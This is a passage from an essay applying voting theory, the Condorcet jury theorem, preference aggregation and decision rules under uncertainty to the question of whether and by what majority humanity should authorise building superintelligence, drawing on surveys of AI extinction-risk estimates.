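People may also care about more than strictness, such as which country would build superintelligence, or whether a company or a public body would own it. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) explain in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* that once voters judge options on several dimensions, a Condorcet winner is certain only under a very unlikely symmetry of opinion. Without that symmetry, a cycle can extend across the whole set of options. A partial remedy is to require a 64% majority for one option to defeat another. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) found in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that,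 under certain conditions, no rival can then defeat the mean voter's favourite.

### Voting on the reasons or on the result

A drafter can also change the answer by asking voters about their reasons. Suppose everyone agrees that humanity should build superintelligence if and only if it would be safe and its benefits fairly shared. Three equal blocs answer as follows.

| | Would it be safe? | Would the benefits be fairly shared? | Should humanity build it? |
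|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but only one bloc accepts both, so a majority rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They prove that no rule, including majority voting, can work for every combination of rational opinions, treat all people and all propositions alike, and still guarantee that the group's judgements are complete and logically coherent.

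The group therefore has to choose whether to vote on the premises or on the conclusion. If it votes on the premises, it builds and can give coherent reasons. It can also send each question to the people best placed to answer it, as the Statement on Superintelligence does by leaving safety to scientists. If it votes on the conclusion, it does not build, but it cannot give coherent reasons. A government that wanted to overcome the objections would not know whether to work on safety or on fairness, because most members think building would be safe and most think it would be fair.

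Voting on the premises can produce a "yes" when a direct vote on building would produce a "no", but never the reverse. Anyone who supports building must accept every premise, so a majority for building guarantees a majority for each premise. But each premise can have majority support even when most people reject at least one of them and therefore don't support building.

Voting on the premises can even produce a result that every voter opposes. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. They will do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two to one, although all three oppose the sacrifice. If building superintelligence depended on three conditions instead of two, a vote on the premises could likewise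 authorise building it when no voter wanted to. This is a good reason to vote on the conclusion as well, particularly when nobody could undo the decision.

The Statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" leaves this choice open. If buy-in means that the public supports building, people vote on the conclusion. If it means only that they accept how the benefits would be shared, the prohibition could end while a majority still opposed building.

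List and Pettit also consider requiring more than a bare majority. With three propositions, the group's judgements cannot contradict one another if it accepts only what more than two-thirds of its members accept. But every majority in the table is exactly two-thirds, so this group would reach no judgement, and the default would apply.

### How often this happens

Cycles appear to be rare in real elections. Barbaro and Kurella used 424,413 survey responses to reconstruct how voters ranked the parties or candidates in 253 elections across 59 countries. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They suggest that a few familiar political conflicts, such as left against right, give most people's rankings a similar structure. Opinion on superintelligence may not have that structure yet, because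 most people have had far less time to think about it than about their political parties. Still, the only direct evidence, the AI Policy Institute's survey, shows a Condorcet winner, which beat the other options by large margins.

The details of procedure matter less when there is a clear Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. An article on Brexit published by the economics site VoxEU conjectures that such an option would prevail in Parliament whatever the order of the votes. But the option must be on the ballot, and the voting rule must compare options in pairs. Suppose that 40% of voters want to build superintelligence fast, 35% want never to build it, and 25% want to build it under rules, which is everyone else's second choice. Building under rules beats building fast by 60 to 40 and never building by 65 to 35, but it comes last if each person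 votes only for a favourite. YouGov saw a similar weakness in Theresa May's Brexit deal, which seemed to do better when compared with either leaving without a deal or remaining than with both at once.

Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian proposed a procedure for Brexit that would put every option with a minimum level of support on the ballot and eliminate the least popular in each round until two remained. In the example, voters would eliminate "under rules" in the first round if they all voted sincerely, but strategic voting might save it. If most of the 25% would rather build fast than never build, supporters of "never" can foresee losing the final round, and enough of them could vote for "under rules" to keep it on the ballot.

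## How large a majority should building require?

When the only options are building superintelligence and not building it, majority rule escapes Arrow's theorem, and the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that no other rule shares all its virtues. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, explain his conditions:

- The rule gives a result, possibly a tie, for every combination of votes.
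- It treats voters equally, so it matters how many people vote for an option but not who they are.
- It treats the options equally, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It responds to changes of mind. Gaining a vote never hurts an option, and one voter changing sides is enough to break a tie.

Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Requiring a two-thirds majority to build breaks the third, because 60% of voters could then block building but could not authorise it.

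Goodin and List also consider requiring a two-thirds majority for either decision. This treats the options equally, but a vote of 60 to 40 counts as a tie and has to be settled some other way. They suggest leaving such ties to lower levels of government, much as an appeals court that splits evenly lets the lower court's judgment stand. This would work badly for superintelligence, since any country that chose to build it would be choosing for the others.

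Requiring a supermajority to build means treating the two options unequally, which needs a reason. The obvious one is that a group that refuses can vote again next year, while a group that builds may be unable to undo it. If the vote is repeated, a single "yes" is enough for building to go ahead. Suppose building would be a mistake, and each annual vote has a 5% chance of approving it anyway. If those errors are independent, the chance of approval within 20 years is 64%. Refusing also does irreversible harm, because some people would die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. But a year's delay forfeits one year of benefits, whereas human extinction would forfeit every later year as well.

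### Votes as evidence

The Condorcet jury theorem offers a way to calculate how unequal the treatment should be. It assumes that the question has a right answer and that voters judge it independently. Under those assumptions, one can infer the probability that building is right from the result of a vote.

Let *p* be the probability that a voter is right, whichever answer is correct. A yes vote is then *p*/(1−*p*) times as likely if building is right as if it is wrong. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of building by that number and each no divides them by it, so a yes and a no cancel out. Only the margin of yes over no, *m*, remains:

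odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (*p*/(1−*p*))^*m*

In an example from List (2004), *On the significance of the absolute margin*, a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

The group should build if the odds after the vote exceed the cost of wrongly building divided by the cost of wrongly refusing. Let *R* be that cost ratio multiplied by the prior odds that building is wrong. The condition becomes (*p*/(1−*p*))^*m* > *R*, and taking logarithms gives the required margin:

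*m* > ln(*R*) / ln(*p*/(1−*p*))

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved that a rule of this form maximises the expected benefit. They also allowed for voters of unequal ability. The vote of someone who is right with probability *p* should have a weight proportional to ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), so someone who is right 75% of the time would get about five and a half times the weight of someone who is right 55% of the time.

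If wrongly building is 100 times as bad as wrongly refusing, and the odds before the vote are 10 to 1 against building being right, then *R* is 1,000. With *p* = 0.55, the formula gives 6.91/0.20, or about 34.4, so the margin must be at least 35 votes. The table shows how many yes votes groups of different sizes would need if everyone voted.

| Chance that each voter is right | Minimum margin | Yes votes needed out of 9 | Out of 101 | Out of 1,001 |
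|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 173 | Impossible | Impossible | 587 |
| 55% | 35 | Impossible | 68 | 518 |
| 60% | 18 | Impossible | 60 | 510 |
| 75% | 7 | 8 | 54 | 504 |

Nine voters who are each right 55% of the time cannot justify building, even if they are unanimous. Their agreement multiplies the odds by about 6, but building requires a factor of 1,000. Nitzan and Paroush note that a decision-maker in this position should not consult the voters. Nine voters who were each right 75% of the time would be worth consulting, because eight yes votes would be enough.

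The required share falls quickly as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the threshold is 67%. With eight billion such voters, building needs only 18 votes more than half. Raising the stakes adds few votes, because the required margin of yes over no votes depends on the logarithm of *R*. Increasing *R* from a thousand to a million raises that margin from 35 to 69.

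So if voters were independent, the danger of catastrophe would be almost no reason to demand a supermajority of humanity, and demanding one would do harm. List proves that if the required share is higher than *p*, the chance of approving building when it is right falls towards zero as the electorate grows. With a two-thirds requirement and *p* = 0.55, a project that deserved approval would fail because only about 55% of a huge electorate would vote for it.

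A small group faces a similar problem even with the correct margin. When building is right, 101 voters would reach the required 68 yes votes less than 1% of the time, while 1,001 voters would reach the required 518 about 98% of the time. Consulting more independent people avoids both errors much better than requiring near-unanimity from a few.

### Shared mistakes

Real voters are not independent. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, and adding jurors does not make it less misleading. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the shared evidence points to the truth, however competent the jurors are.

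This limit matters a great deal when one error is much worse than the other. Suppose everyone judges superintelligence on the same safety tests, and these tests point the wrong way one time in ten, whether or not building is right. Even a unanimous vote of eight billion people can then multiply the odds that building is right by only 9. If *R* is 1,000, no majority is large enough to justify building, and the remedy is better tests.

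A supermajority makes more sense when groups of people rely on the same evidence. Suppose humanity gets its opinions from 101 independent sources with equal audiences, and each audience votes as its source suggests. If each source is right 55% of the time, building again requires support from 68 of them, and so from about 67% of humanity. With 1,001 sources, it would require about 52%. Nobody knows how many independent sources of opinion about superintelligence there are, so we cannot derive a precise threshold from the jury theorem.

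A large share may also show that the evidence is clear. Dietrich and List suggest that a juror might interpret overwhelming evidence correctly 95% of the time and ambiguous evidence only 55%. A vote of 95% in favour would then suggest that the evidence was overwhelming, and such evidence is arguably less likely to mislead. *What is special about the proportion?*, a research report on special majority voting, adds that the share could also matter because voters' competence may depend on the size of the group. For instance, one voter among billions has little reason to study the question.

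Voters may also lean towards one answer. List shows that if people are better at recognising a good project than a bad one, or the reverse, the margin alone is no longer enough to judge whether building is right. Suppose that 70% of people would vote for building if it were right, and 45% if it were wrong. In a very large electorate, a yes vote above about 58% would then be evidence that building is right, so a modest supermajority is justified even though the voters are independent. But if the public leans towards caution, so that 55% would vote yes if building were right and 30% if it were wrong, the threshold falls to about 42%. American polls suggest a cautious public, which on this argument alone would be a reason to require *less* than a majority.

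### Voters with different interests

The jury theorem assumes that people disagree only because some of them are mistaken. But some people may oppose superintelligence because it would harm them, and others may support it because they would benefit. They would then be voting for their own interests, and a yes vote does not offset a no vote if the opponents would lose more than the supporters would gain.

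The economist Martin Weitzman considered such a conflict over geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might cost about eight billion dollars a year, so one medium-sized economy could do it alone and impose the result on everyone else. Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem because, without a binding rule, the country that wants the most cooling decides how much the whole world gets.

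In Weitzman's model, each person has a preferred amount of geoengineering, and each unit above that amount harms them more than each unit below it. Weitzman set the ratio, "somewhat arbitrarily", at three to one. If 80 out of 100 people want slightly more, an increase benefits each of them by one unit, or 80 in total, and harms each of the other 20 by three units, or 60 in total, so it is worthwhile. If only 70 want more, the benefit is 70 and the harm is 90. The benefit and harm are equal when 75 want more. Weitzman therefore proposed that an increase should need three-quarters of the votes and a decrease only one-quarter, and he proved that this rule minimises the total loss in his model.

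For a yes-or-no decision, the same arithmetic sets a far higher threshold than the jury theorem. If each loser would lose 1,000 times what each winner would gain, building needs more than 99.9% support. In the jury model, the same ratio adds a few dozen votes to a bare majority among billions of voters. The required majority therefore depends heavily on whether people disagree about what superintelligence would do or about whom it would benefit.

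Weitzman's model only partly fits superintelligence. He assumed that everyone's losses have the same three-to-one ratio, and he modelled the choice of a level of geoengineering that a later vote could lower. Under his rule, a quarter of the voters could stop the development of superintelligence, but they could not undo it once a system existed that nobody could switch off. More importantly, someone who votes yes because she thinks the risk is tiny would die with everyone else if she were wrong, so counting her as a winner assumes that she is right.

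### The cost of a higher threshold

*The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gives the classic account of the tradeoff in setting a threshold. It distinguishes the costs that other people's decisions impose on a person from the costs of reaching a decision. A higher threshold reduces the costs imposed by others, which vanish under unanimity because anyone can block a proposal that would harm them. But it also makes decisions more costly to reach, especially near unanimity, where each remaining opponent can hold out for greater concessions. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs, so it varies with the type of decision, and one-half has no special status.

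Superintelligence could do extreme harm to people who voted against it, which favours a very high threshold. Whether to build it is also a single decision, so humanity could do far more bargaining over it than over an annual budget. However, a threshold of 99.9% would let about eight million people out of eight billion block building. If just 1% of voters voted no because they misread the question or wanted to protest, the proposal would fail even if everyone else supported it.

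Unanimity appeals most to those who think that nobody may risk another person's life without consent. As Goodin and List explain, libertarians often accept a supermajority as a practical substitute for everyone's agreement. This argument from rights does not depend on voters being reliable, so it avoids the difficulties of the jury theorem. But it does not clearly lead to two-thirds or three-quarters. A two-thirds vote could still expose about 2.7 billion people to a risk that they had refused, and an advocate of a right to refuse would want to know why theirs had lapsed. (Whether smaller groups should have vetoes of their own is a separate question.)

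### Supermajorities and the status quo

Buchanan and Tullock also say little about the harm a group does by failing to act. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that the existing arrangement often could not win a supermajority either. Suppose that 60% want to build superintelligence and building requires two-thirds. Not building wins with 40% support, and anyone whom superintelligence might have cured loses that chance. The political scientist Douglas Rae similarly argued that putting off a choice is itself a choice with consequences.

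Goodin and List accept that favouring one option is arbitrary unless there is an independent reason for it. In criminal trials, the reason is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The best reply to Barry is that a similar reason applies to superintelligence, if wrongly building it is both worse and harder to correct than wrongly waiting. The threshold can also fall as the evidence improves. If safety research cut *R* from 1,000 to 10, the margin required of voters who are right 55% of the time would drop from 35 votes to 12.

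This reply supports a default of not building, which is different from keeping existing law. American law lets companies try to build superintelligence, and ending debate on a bill in the US Senate takes three-fifths of its members, so the supermajority rule makes it harder to ban the irreversible option. In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed building superhuman AI now, and only 16% wanted development to continue. If a prohibition needed two-thirds in a referendum, that 64% would lose. Anyone who wants a supermajority because building is irreversible should require it for permission to build, and let a simple majority impose a halt.

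### The genome-editing precedent

Scientists have already tried making an irreversible technology wait for public agreement. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington issued a statement on heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways the resulting child could pass on. The statement called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence has nearly the same two conditions. The summit's organisers did not say how large a majority makes a consensus, which society it must come from, or who would announce it.

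The consensus condition soon weakened. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which had co-hosted the summit, concluded that trials could be permissible for serious diseases under strict oversight. It called for continuing public participation but did not make broad consensus a precondition. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong that week, condemned his work as irresponsible but said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit still judged heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

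The restraint has mostly held, though probably more because of laws against the practice in many countries than because of the 2015 condition. If the condition had stated a percentage and named a body to measure it, the 2017 committee would have found it harder to replace consensus with consultation. Those details would not have stopped He, who went ahead without asking the public.

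## Can preferences be combined when people disagree about the odds?

Two people who want the same things can vote differently on superintelligence because one puts the chance that it kills everyone at 1% and the other at 50%. People who disagree about both what is likely and what is good can also vote the same way, because their disagreements cancel out. A ballot that offers only "build" and "don't build" doesn't separate voters' estimates of the odds from their values.

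### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. It also reports that a Harvard audience asked a similar question gave a mean of 50.5%, though people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a typical group. Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

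The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer estimates, collected from a panel of experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median was 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, have tended to give lower estimates. In the institute's 2022 tournament, their median for an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 was about 2%, compared with 12% for specialists.

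The public's estimates are hard to measure. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of US adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, the public put the chance at only 35%. Experts said 62% and superforecasters 70%. Different people answered the two surveys, but it would be strange for a population to think extinction likely and a much smaller disaster unlikely. The answers probably depend a great deal on the form of the question. In an earlier study by the institute, people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, and at about one in 15 million when asked for an answer in the form "one in X".

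Some of the disagreement about catastrophe may be disagreement about how fast AI will improve. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to US adults and to its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Yet the two groups reasoned alike about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

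The report's key findings do not cover catastrophe, but the same pattern could arise there. Suppose two people accept the experts' figures for the chance of catastrophe, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. If one person thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 90% chance, they will put the overall chance of catastrophe at 2.8% and 9.2% respectively.

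That part of the disagreement should not affect a vote on whether to build. A voter needs the probability of catastrophe *if* humanity builds superintelligence. Someone who answered 5% in the 2023 survey might think that superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of existing and a one-in-four chance of being fatal if it does. The institute's rapid scenario is closer to what a voter needs, because it describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. However, its definition of catastrophe would exclude a world in which everyone survived under permanent machine rule.

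We also can't infer what researchers want from the probabilities they give. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when more than 4,000 researchers were asked an open question about what worried them most, existential threat was not the main answer. But Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Both results are compatible with a median estimate of 5% for extinction. Extinction may not be the most likely harm, but a 5% chance of it can still be a good reason to slow down.

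### Harsanyi's theorem

If everyone agreed on the odds, there would be a standard way to combine their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that three assumptions are enough to determine its form:

- Each person maximises expected utility. She gives every outcome a number for how much she values it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and prefers the option with the highest total.
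- The group also maximises expected utility, using the same probabilities as its members.
- The group respects the Pareto principle, including for ties. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Under the Pareto principle, the group must be indifferent between any two gambles that give each member the same expected utility, so its utility for a gamble can depend only on its members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two options, each member's expected utility is the average of her utilities for the two, and the group's must also be the average of its own two. A function of the members' utilities that always averages in this way is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

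Suppose everyone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and two equally large blocs value the status quo at 0 and catastrophe at −100. Success is worth 10 to the first bloc and 2 to the second. Building has an expected utility of 4.5 for the first bloc (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100) and −3.1 for the second. With equal weights the total is 1.4, so the group builds. If the second bloc's weight is one and a half times the first's, the total is −0.15, so the group does not build.

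Harsanyi's theorem does not supply those weights. Setting them requires comparing different people's feelings, which Arrow thought meaningless. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent choices between gambles and may not measure how well off anyone is. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption about the group. If only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum with equal weights ranks the two equally.

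### Why different beliefs break the theorem

In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered a group whose members assign different probabilities to the same events. They assumed that the group forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its values only from their values, that it adopts any probability all members share, and that it respects the Pareto principle. They proved that the group's probabilities must then be those of one particular member, whatever the others believe.

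The problem remains even if the group does not handle beliefs and values separately. In 1995 the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin required only that the group's final preferences maximise expected utility and respect the Pareto principle. He showed that if members' probabilities and utilities are diverse enough, the group must copy one member's preferences. Under a slightly stronger form of the Pareto principle, even copying one member does not meet the requirements.

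A small example shows why. Suppose that humans will either keep control of a superintelligence or lose it. Ann thinks they will keep it with probability 0.9, and Bob with probability 0.1. To respect the Pareto principle, the group has to add up their expected utilities as they themselves calculate them. With equal weights, the total is

0.9 × Ann's utility if humans keep control + 0.1 × Ann's utility if they lose it
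+ 0.1 × Bob's utility if humans keep control + 0.9 × Bob's utility if they lose it

Ann's interests count nine times as much as Bob's in the world where humans keep control, but only a ninth as much in the world where they lose it. A group that maximises expected utility must have one set of values for both worlds. Changing the weights doesn't help, since the ratio of Ann's influence to Bob's will still differ between the worlds unless Ann and Bob assign them the same probabilities.

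The conflict disappears if Ann and Bob have the same utilities, because the group can then adopt those utilities and average the two probabilities. Disagreement about the odds is therefore much easier to handle among people who want the same things. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, which helps, but people disagree about how much risk the benefits would justify and what a superintelligence should do if it works.

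### Spurious unanimity

When people disagree about both the odds and what they value, they can vote unanimously for something that is bad on any view of the odds. Suppose humanity is split into two equal groups. Group A hopes that superintelligence will lead to a single world government strong enough to end war. Group B hopes that it will break up governments and leave power with individuals. Each group values its favourite outcome at 1, the other group's at 0 and the status quo at 0.6, and each thinks its own favourite is 90% likely if humanity builds superintelligence.

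Both groups expect 0.9 from building and 0.6 from the status quo, so everyone votes to build. But if they shared any single probability *q* of a world government, group A would expect *q* from building and group B would expect 1 − *q*. The average across humanity would then be 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from the status quo. Mongin called this kind of agreement, which depends on people disagreeing about the odds, spurious unanimity.

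A supermajority requirement does not protect against this. If the two groups each made up 45% of humanity and the other 10% opposed building, the proposal would still pass with 90% of the vote.

Similarly, two rival governments may both prefer a race to a treaty if each expects to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the other, though at least one must be wrong about who will win. Unanimous refusal can also be spurious. If each group in the example instead fears that the *other* group's favourite outcome is 90% likely, and the status quo is worth only 0.4, everyone expects 0.1 from building and votes against it. Yet the groups' average expected value under any shared probability is still 0.5.

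### Restricting the Pareto principle

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin took the most radical position, arguing that agreement binds society only when people also agree on their reasons. If they reach the same preference from conflicting beliefs and values, the Pareto principle should not apply. A vote to build would then have to record why people supported it, and a unanimous "yes" from groups A and B would carry no special authority. Mongin's argument leaves open what society should do instead.

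In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed keeping the Pareto principle only for choices in which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. If the group and its members all maximise expected utility, this weaker principle implies that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. For groups A and B, equal weights give a world government a probability of 0.5 and building superintelligence a value of 0.5, so the two together keep the status quo.

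Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose two engineers both think a superintelligence would be 90% likely to be safe. One trusts control method A and has found a fatal flaw in method B, while the other trusts B and has found a fatal flaw in A. If they compared notes, they would conclude that neither method works. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance. It is a reason to have experts share their evidence before anyone averages their probabilities.

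Gilboa, Schmeidler and Larry Samuelson proposed a different condition in 2014, with financial speculation in mind. Two traders who bet against each other both expect to gain, but no single forecast could make the bet attractive to both. Under the no-betting Pareto condition, unanimous support for a change counts only if at least one probability would lead everyone to support it. Group A would support building only if a world government were more than 60% likely, and group B only if it were less than 40% likely. No probability satisfies both, so the unanimous vote does not count and the default applies.

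The two conditions can conflict when people disagree about catastrophe. Suppose a young mother and a dying man both value success at 1 and the status quo at 0. She values catastrophe at −99, because she has so much to lose, and he values it at −1. She would build if the probability of catastrophe were below 1%, and she thinks it is 0.5%. He would build if it were below 50%, and he thinks it is 40%, so both vote to build.

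At her estimate of 0.5%, both would support building, so the vote passes the no-betting test. But averaging their estimates gives a catastrophe probability of about 20%. Adding their utilities makes success worth 2 and catastrophe −100, so building is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 2%. Combining their views this way therefore favors not building, even though both chose to build.

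| Rule | Groups A and B | The mother and the dying man |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto principle | Build | Build |
| Mongin's objection | The vote has no special authority | The vote has no special authority |
| Pareto only for agreed probabilities, with equal weights | Don't build | Don't build |
| No-betting Pareto | The default applies | Build |

The right verdict in the last column is not obvious. Neither person is betting against the other, since both would lose from a catastrophe, and overruling two adults who agree could seem paternalistic. But the mother would be horrified to learn that the dying man thinks the risk is 40%, and if he is right, she is making a terrible mistake. The no-betting test requires only that *some* probability would justify the vote, even if it is the most optimistic estimate in the group. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong suggested a stricter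 test, also in 2014, which would approve a change only if it raised total welfare at every probability from the lowest estimate in the group to the highest. It rejects building for groups A and B. For the mother and the dying man it gives no verdict, because building raises total welfare at 0.5% and lowers it at 40%.

All these conditions concern unanimous votes, which humanity will never produce, but they are still relevant to ordinary majorities, which can also consist of people with incompatible hopes. A government could check for this by asking yes voters what they expect a superintelligence to do and whether they would still support building one if they expected something else.

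### Pooling the probabilities first

Another approach leaves the odds to experts and asks the public only about values. Each voter would state the highest probability of catastrophe she would accept, a panel would estimate the actual probability, and humanity would build superintelligence if enough voters' limits were above that estimate. This approach resembles the two conditions of the Statement on Superintelligence. Under this rule, the mother would vote no and the dying man would vote yes at any estimate between 1% and 50%.

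This procedure has the drawback that Hylland and Zeckhauser identified. Suppose every voter would accept a risk of up to 5% and believes the risk is 20%, but the experts put it at 3%. The procedure authorises building although nobody would have voted for it. That may be right if the experts know better, but it would be hard to claim that the decision had strong public buy-in.

Experts also disagree about the odds, so someone must combine their estimates. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. If the public would accept a 10% risk, building would be acceptable using the median but not the mean. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates, and the median doesn't reflect how high those estimates were.

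Averaging probabilities can also give different results depending on whether the panel averages before or after it considers new evidence. Suppose two experts put the chance that a system is safe at 90% and 10%, and the system then passes a test that safe systems are four times as likely to pass as unsafe ones. If the panel averages first and then takes account of the test, it goes from 50% to 80%. If each expert takes account of the test first, they reach about 97% and 31%, which average to 64%. A chair who wanted approval would therefore average before the test. Geometric pooling multiplies the two experts' odds and takes the square root, which gives 80% in either order. But under this method, a single expert who declares catastrophe impossible brings the pooled probability of catastrophe down to zero.

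### Who would choose the experts?

The estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* show how much the membership of a panel could matter. It lists eleven people, including Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, whose definitions of doom vary. If we use the middle of each range, and the stated limit where someone gave only a limit, the mean estimate is about 41%. Without the three most pessimistic members, the mean falls to about 22%, while the median falls only from 20% to 19%. If governments or campaigners appointed the panel, they could shift a mean by nominating people with extreme views, so a median would be safer.

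Past accuracy gives little basis for choosing experts, although it sounds like a more neutral criterion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had known answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. On four AI benchmarks, though, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. More importantly, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so choosing the best short-term forecasters would have favoured neither optimists nor pessimists.

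The tournament's results do support pooling itself. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but the questions were all short-term.

A more recent study, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. A panel chosen on that record would include the company leaders, who have the most to gain from a vote to build. Predicting AI's capabilities accurately also doesn't guarantee good judgment about whether anyone can control it.

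Opponents could each appoint half of the panel and have its members debate the question. The institute tried something like this in 2023, with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. After weeks of discussion the two sides still disagreed widely, so the panel's answer would have depended mostly on how many seats each side had. The next tournament questions resolve in 2030 and may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold distinctive views on existential risk, but humanity may have to decide about superintelligence before then.

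## How should a group choose when nobody knows the odds?

Pooling experts' estimates always produces a number, even when none of the experts has a good basis for theirs. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. We face deep uncertainty, meaning that no single set of probabilities is justified. In *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation under such uncertainty, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer. Sometimes we can defend a range, such as 5% to 50%, but nothing more precise, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty.

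The economist Milton Friedman denied that there are situations in which nobody knows the odds, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, so being able to infer probabilities doesn't make them a good basis for policy.

Experts who don't know the exact odds may still be able to estimate a range. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that they can break the risk into parts and look for precedents, such as AI systems that pursued unintended goals or species that humans drove to extinction. Suppose a superintelligence has a 20% to 80% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one has a 20% to 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 4% to 64% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment.

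### Four decision rules

Suppose that everyone in a group agrees on how good each outcome would be:

| | If superintelligence is safe | If it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Wait and test | 80 | 30 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 |

Decision theorists nearly all agree that a group should discard any option that another option matches or beats in every case. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that the hard part is choosing among the remaining options. Here, building now, waiting, and never building all remain, because building now is best if superintelligence is safe, never building is best if it isn't, and waiting is second in both cases.

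In the formulas below, *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of option *a* in state *s*, and *p* is the probability that superintelligence is unsafe.

Expected utility, the rule in Harsanyi's theorem, weights the payoffs by a single best guess for *p*:

max over *a* of (1 − *p*) × *u*(*a*, safe) + *p* × *u*(*a*, unsafe)

Maximin over outcomes ignores probabilities. The group looks at the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

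max over *a* of [min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*)]

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, uses a range of probabilities *P*. The group calculates each option's expected utility at the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option with the highest result:

max over *a* of [min over *p* in *P* of the expected utility of *a*]

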